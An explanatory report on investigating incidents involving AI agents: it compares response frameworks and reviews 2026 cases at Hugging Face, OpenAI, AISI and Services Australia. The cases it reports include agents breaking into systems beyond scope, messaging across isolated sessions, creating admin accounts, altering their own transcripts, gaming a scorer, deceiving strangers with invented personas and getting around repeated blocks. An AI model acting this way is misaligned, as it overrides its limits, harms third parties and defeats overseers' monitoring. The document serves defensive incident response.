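*Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts from universities and companies, recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm. One input and one output might be enough for a simpler AI system, but a report on the refund incident would need at least the ticket, the failed lookup, the configuration file, the export and the email. The paper also separates what an agent could do from what it did, so a report would list both the tools available and the tools used, and both the autonomy the design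 allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised. In the refund case, this would show that the agent had an export tool it never needed for refunds, which is easy to overlook in a list of its actions.

A single sequence of events can look more certain than it is. Clocks on different systems differ, which may reverse the apparent order of two events. According to the paper, the people involved may also disagree about what happened, and a compromised agent may manipulate its logs. The report should give the source of each time and show any gaps.

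### How the published frameworks compare

These frameworks cover different parts of the work:

| Step | CoSAI | SC Media | *Beyond Predictable Paths* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Forensic copies before containment | Six kinds of agent evidence, before the state of the system changes | Full context and memory, protected from tampering |
| Ask | Which components, users and data the incident affects | Which agent acted, and on whose authority | Who started the action, and under which identity |
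| Search | Connect events by session and trace numbers | Work back to the first departure, then forwards to the effects | Lists what to report, not how to search |
| Rehearse | Quarterly discussions and timed drills | A two-minute test of the delegation chain | Outside its subject |

CoSAI is the most useful source on evidence and containment. Its investigation stage lists what to collect and analyse but leaves the responder to decide the order of the search. SC Media's programme gives an order, but it depends on a register of what each agent is allowed to do. SC Media says most organisations don't have one, and suggests keeping a list by hand of the most consequential agents, their tools and their owners until they do.

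The frameworks differ on whether logs must include the model's reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends saving all reasoning text, partly because it may reveal an attack on the reasoning itself. SC Media argues that a plan that requires this text will fail because most systems in use don't expose it. It recommends recording the information the agent had at each step, what it chose and the result. This is the safer minimum, and reasoning text can supplement it where available.

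### Rehearsing the search

A team can test its search by planting events in the log. For example, another team adds 20 improper actions, using invented customers and test tokens, and keeps the list where the responders can't read it. If the responders find 17, the search has a measured recall of 85 per cent. With so few events, the true figure could be from about 62 to 97 per cent, but that is far more informative than a random sample that finds nothing. People who know the detectors tend to plant events that the detectors catch, so somebody else should design at least half of them. After the exercise, each planted event needs an annotation that identifies it as a test, or it may end up in a baseline or a breach notice.

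Replaying a past incident tests the team under more realistic conditions. The responders work from a copy of the old log in a separate system, which hides every annotation whose `judged_at` is later than the point they have reached, so they see only what their colleagues could see at the time. Staff may remember the case, so it helps to change the names. Jajodia and colleagues did this with their exercises to stop AI models from recalling published solutions. Running the replay again with all current annotations visible shows how much time newer detectors would have saved.

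In both exercises, the team should time how long it takes to answer each of the four opening questions. CoSAI recommends measuring response times in technical drills. SC Media says a team should be able to trace any credential in use through the full delegation chain to a person within two minutes. Separate times for each question are more useful than a total. Suppose a team identifies the agents after 9 minutes and the credentials after 14, confirms after 22 that the activity has stopped, but needs more than three hours to determine whose data left. Identifying agents faster won't help that team much. It probably needs better labels on outgoing data, and it can test whether they help in the next drill.

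## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about logs

In the summer of 2026, several organisations had to search their records of agent activity to investigate real incidents. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published their findings.

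### Hugging Face sorts 17,613 actions

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security telemetry, the events and measurements from its systems. The models helped it detect the intrusion through a correlation between several signals. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early signs as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. The agents were active over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. A signal may therefore have gone unread for a while, though the company doesn't say so.

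The responders then ran their own AI agents over the attacker's log to build a timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real effects from decoys. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, counts 17,613 actions over five days, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. At ten seconds per item, a person would need 49 hours to read every action and 17 hours to read one line per cluster. Hugging Face estimates that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but the disclosure gives neither timings nor an error rate for the models.

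Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Responders can start with the successful ones to learn what the agents reached, while the failures help to show what the agents were looking for. Fortune also reports that whenever the agents made a destructive call to a cloud service, they requested only a simulation. A detector that checked only the calls' names, not their arguments, would have reported destruction that never happened.

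Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models run by other companies. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Zhang and colleagues had some of their audit requests refused in the same way, so a detector built on a hosted model may stop producing labels just when events become serious. Hugging Face advises other organisations to vet an in-house model before they need it.

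The company was fortunate to have the log. According to its technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent had used an outside code sandbox as its base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion, matched them with its own platform logs, and used open-weight models to decipher most of the encrypted content. The 17,613 actions are those it could recover, and the true total may be higher.

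The case provides little evidence about annotations made at the time of recording. Every action in the recovered log came from the attacker, so the share of relevant events, *p* in the precision formula, is 1. Any detector that labels at least one action therefore has a precision of 1, however many false positives it would produce in ordinary traffic. Hugging Face had already separated the attacker's actions from the work of its legitimate users and programs before the models classified them, whereas a detector running on 11 July would have had to find them in all that traffic.

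Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the incident, distinguishing the whole recovered campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside its own systems. A responder needs both figures, because they determine which logs to search and for which hours.

One can only infer which annotations would have helped. The most likely is "used from an unexpected place", since the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own services from machines outside the company. A session label that added up several weak probes might also have triggered an earlier alert. An "outside the task" label would have made no difference, because only OpenAI had a record of the agents' task. A "personal data present" label would have helped little, since the only customer content the agents reached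 was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test.

### OpenAI's earlier alerts

OpenAI had warnings several weeks before the break-in. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but in May they began leaving messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes three later alerts:

| Date | Alert | Response |
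|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Trouble on the package server, which had failed the night before | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
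| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs, and connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July |

The first two alerts were correct, and people investigated both. Another label on the scanning would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, because the responders already knew which test was responsible. People seem to have missed the wider pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. If a detector had labelled each entry on the board "message between isolated sessions" from May onwards, the June responders could have counted the agents involved and learned how long they had been communicating. The inference that these labels would have helped assumes that a higher count would have led to a different decision.

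The owner check from the credential annotations would have been useless at first because OpenAI had given all these agents the same credential for the package server. They could use it to write messages without exploiting any flaw. Later, agents created administrator accounts for themselves, and responders removed 22 of these on 20 July. With an "account created by an agent" label, responders could have listed these accounts directly.

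The alert of 19 July came from identity activity, which is not on the federal key practices' list of things to monitor. Credentials also connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had said publicly that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

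OpenAI's chronology starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. Under a 90-day retention period, the record of that write would have expired on 19 July, the day of the third alert. OpenAI had preserved the server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, which probably made the later reconstruction much easier.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring judges agents' reasoning and actions, so the claim is close to evidence for annotating logs as they are recorded. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened, and it gives no false-positive rate with the claim. The June alert also shows that an early warning may not lead anyone to stop a run.

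OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An annotation's pointer to its evidence is probably more useful in that half hour than its confidence score, because the staff have to check the event themselves.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers had access to about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

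The review used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, or about $310 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for experiments. Following up a single alert with Li and colleagues' search tool costs far less, but the METR team had to explain why hundreds of agents had cooperated, and each transcript was extremely long. The team delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable".

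Getting the records took longer than planned. The team had intended to stay for two days but returned twice, first to run more experiments and clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and then because OpenAI offered a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Even then, the records lacked a small fraction of the activity. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, the ability to run the models themselves and permission to interview staff.

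The researchers also had to annotate the messages after the fact. The classifier they used to sort them by purpose was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories. Anyone who draws up a list of labels should expect a similar problem, and test whether the detector can tell closely related labels apart before responders rely on them.

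One of their mistakes came from a missing link between agent names and session numbers. They first took "PHASEONE", a term in the messages, for a stage of a joint project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents had chosen their own names, so a table matching those names with session numbers would probably have prevented the confusion. Such a table belongs in the base record, and no security label would have fixed the problem.

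Some agents tried to alter their own transcripts, which is a good reason to keep the log where agents can't write to it.

Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning text that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. A responder could stop the attack without knowing which explanation was true, but someone redesigning the test would want to know. The two accounts also show why causes need their own annotations.

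OpenAI published its report separately, and the METR team did not see it before publication or check its claims. Their review therefore provides no support for the claim that today's monitoring would have raised the alarm a day earlier.

### An hour at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

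On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Staff reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days, using automated scans and expert reading.

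The hour is counted from the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so detection took between two and three and a half days. After the alert, AISI quickly traced the behaviour to a cyber test and stopped the test. Unlike most companies, it could stop every run without cutting off a customer. OpenAI had also quickly traced an alert to a cyber test on 27 June, but it let the test continue.

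AISI says that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A plausible example is a label for messages to people outside the institute, since the agent contacted strangers directly, which the test didn't call for. A "found during the task" label might also have helped. According to OpenAI's account of the case, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The label would have marked that token and pointed reviewers to a connection between two runs. Both suggestions are inferences from the published descriptions.

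A check against a declared scope would have made little difference. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access without telling the agents what they could use it for, so there was no written limit to check against. An AI model could still have flagged deceiving a stranger as improper, but only by its own standard. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the task appeared solvable only by going beyond the agent's intended scope. A reviewer can discover this only if the log contains the exact prompt the agent received.

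The agent edited some of its public activity after someone challenged the code, so the harness's record of the original calls is better evidence than the public pages.

### 84 days before Services Australia knew

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* transcript (2026) confirms that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the agency's public portal for Medicare statistics in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports the later dates from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

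OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June to 10 September. This count seems to combine an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. In either time zone alone, the interval is 83 days. One day hardly matters here, but the same mistake in a search filter could exclude the event a responder is looking for.

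Most of the delay came before anybody at OpenAI knew about the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, so detection took about 54 days and notification another 30. OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notification email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency found it more than 35 hours later during its daily check.

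Annotations might have shortened the 54 days. The agent had been blocked repeatedly and had found a way around the blocks, so a session label such as "continued after refusal" would have shown the reviewers which sessions to read first. That label alone would not have been enough, because if one run in 1,000 carried it (an invented rate), a billion runs would still contain a million labelled sessions. A second label, such as one for sessions involving non-public files on somebody else's server, would have reduced the number further. These are inferences.

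Credential labels would have made no difference, because the agent got in without an account or password. A personal-data label should have flagged nothing, since OpenAI saw no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Good pointers to the evidence might have shortened the 30 days of validation, but annotations can't ensure that a company sends an email or that the recipient opens it.

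The four delays can now be compared:

| Incident | From first access or action to detection | From detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, detected by Hugging Face | At most about 2½ days inside its systems | None needed, as it was the victim |
| Hugging Face, detected by OpenAI | 9 days, from 11 to 20 July | Same day |
| AISI's tests | 2 to 3½ days | AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report |
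| Medicare portal, detected by OpenAI | About 54 days | About 30 days |

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it informed Services Australia a month after finding the breach. Hugging Face had already announced its incident and could confirm the match at once. Services Australia didn't know there was anything to look for, so it depended entirely on OpenAI's message.

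### Do annotations speed up a response?

Neither these investigations nor the studies of detectors and search tools in the earlier sections compared responders who had annotations with responders who didn't, although someone may have done so elsewhere. The case for annotations therefore rests on detector accuracy, calculations of how much a person can read, and companies' accounts of their own incidents.

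The closest measurement of what labels add is the time saved in SherAgent's user study, but that study tested an AI search assistant, so it doesn't show how much labels help people who search a log with ordinary filters. Hugging Face also saved days by using AI analysis after the event. A team could get the same benefit from an unannotated log if it had kept the right material and had a model that would process it.

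A direct test would give responders the same planted incident in two versions of a log, one with annotations and one without. It should measure how long they take to answer each of the four opening questions. It should also count the relevant events each person misses, because a responder who trusts the labels too much may finish early with a wrong answer.

Such a test needs more people than most security teams employ. Suppose the time to find whose data left varies between responders with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and annotations save 30 minutes on average. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

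2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (60/30)² ≈ 63 people.

About 32 people are enough if each person instead works on two different incidents, one with annotations and one without, and the difference between the two times also has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Half should start with the annotated log, so that practice doesn't favour either version, and each incident should appear equally often with and without annotations. Several companies could share the work by running the same two incidents in their next drills.
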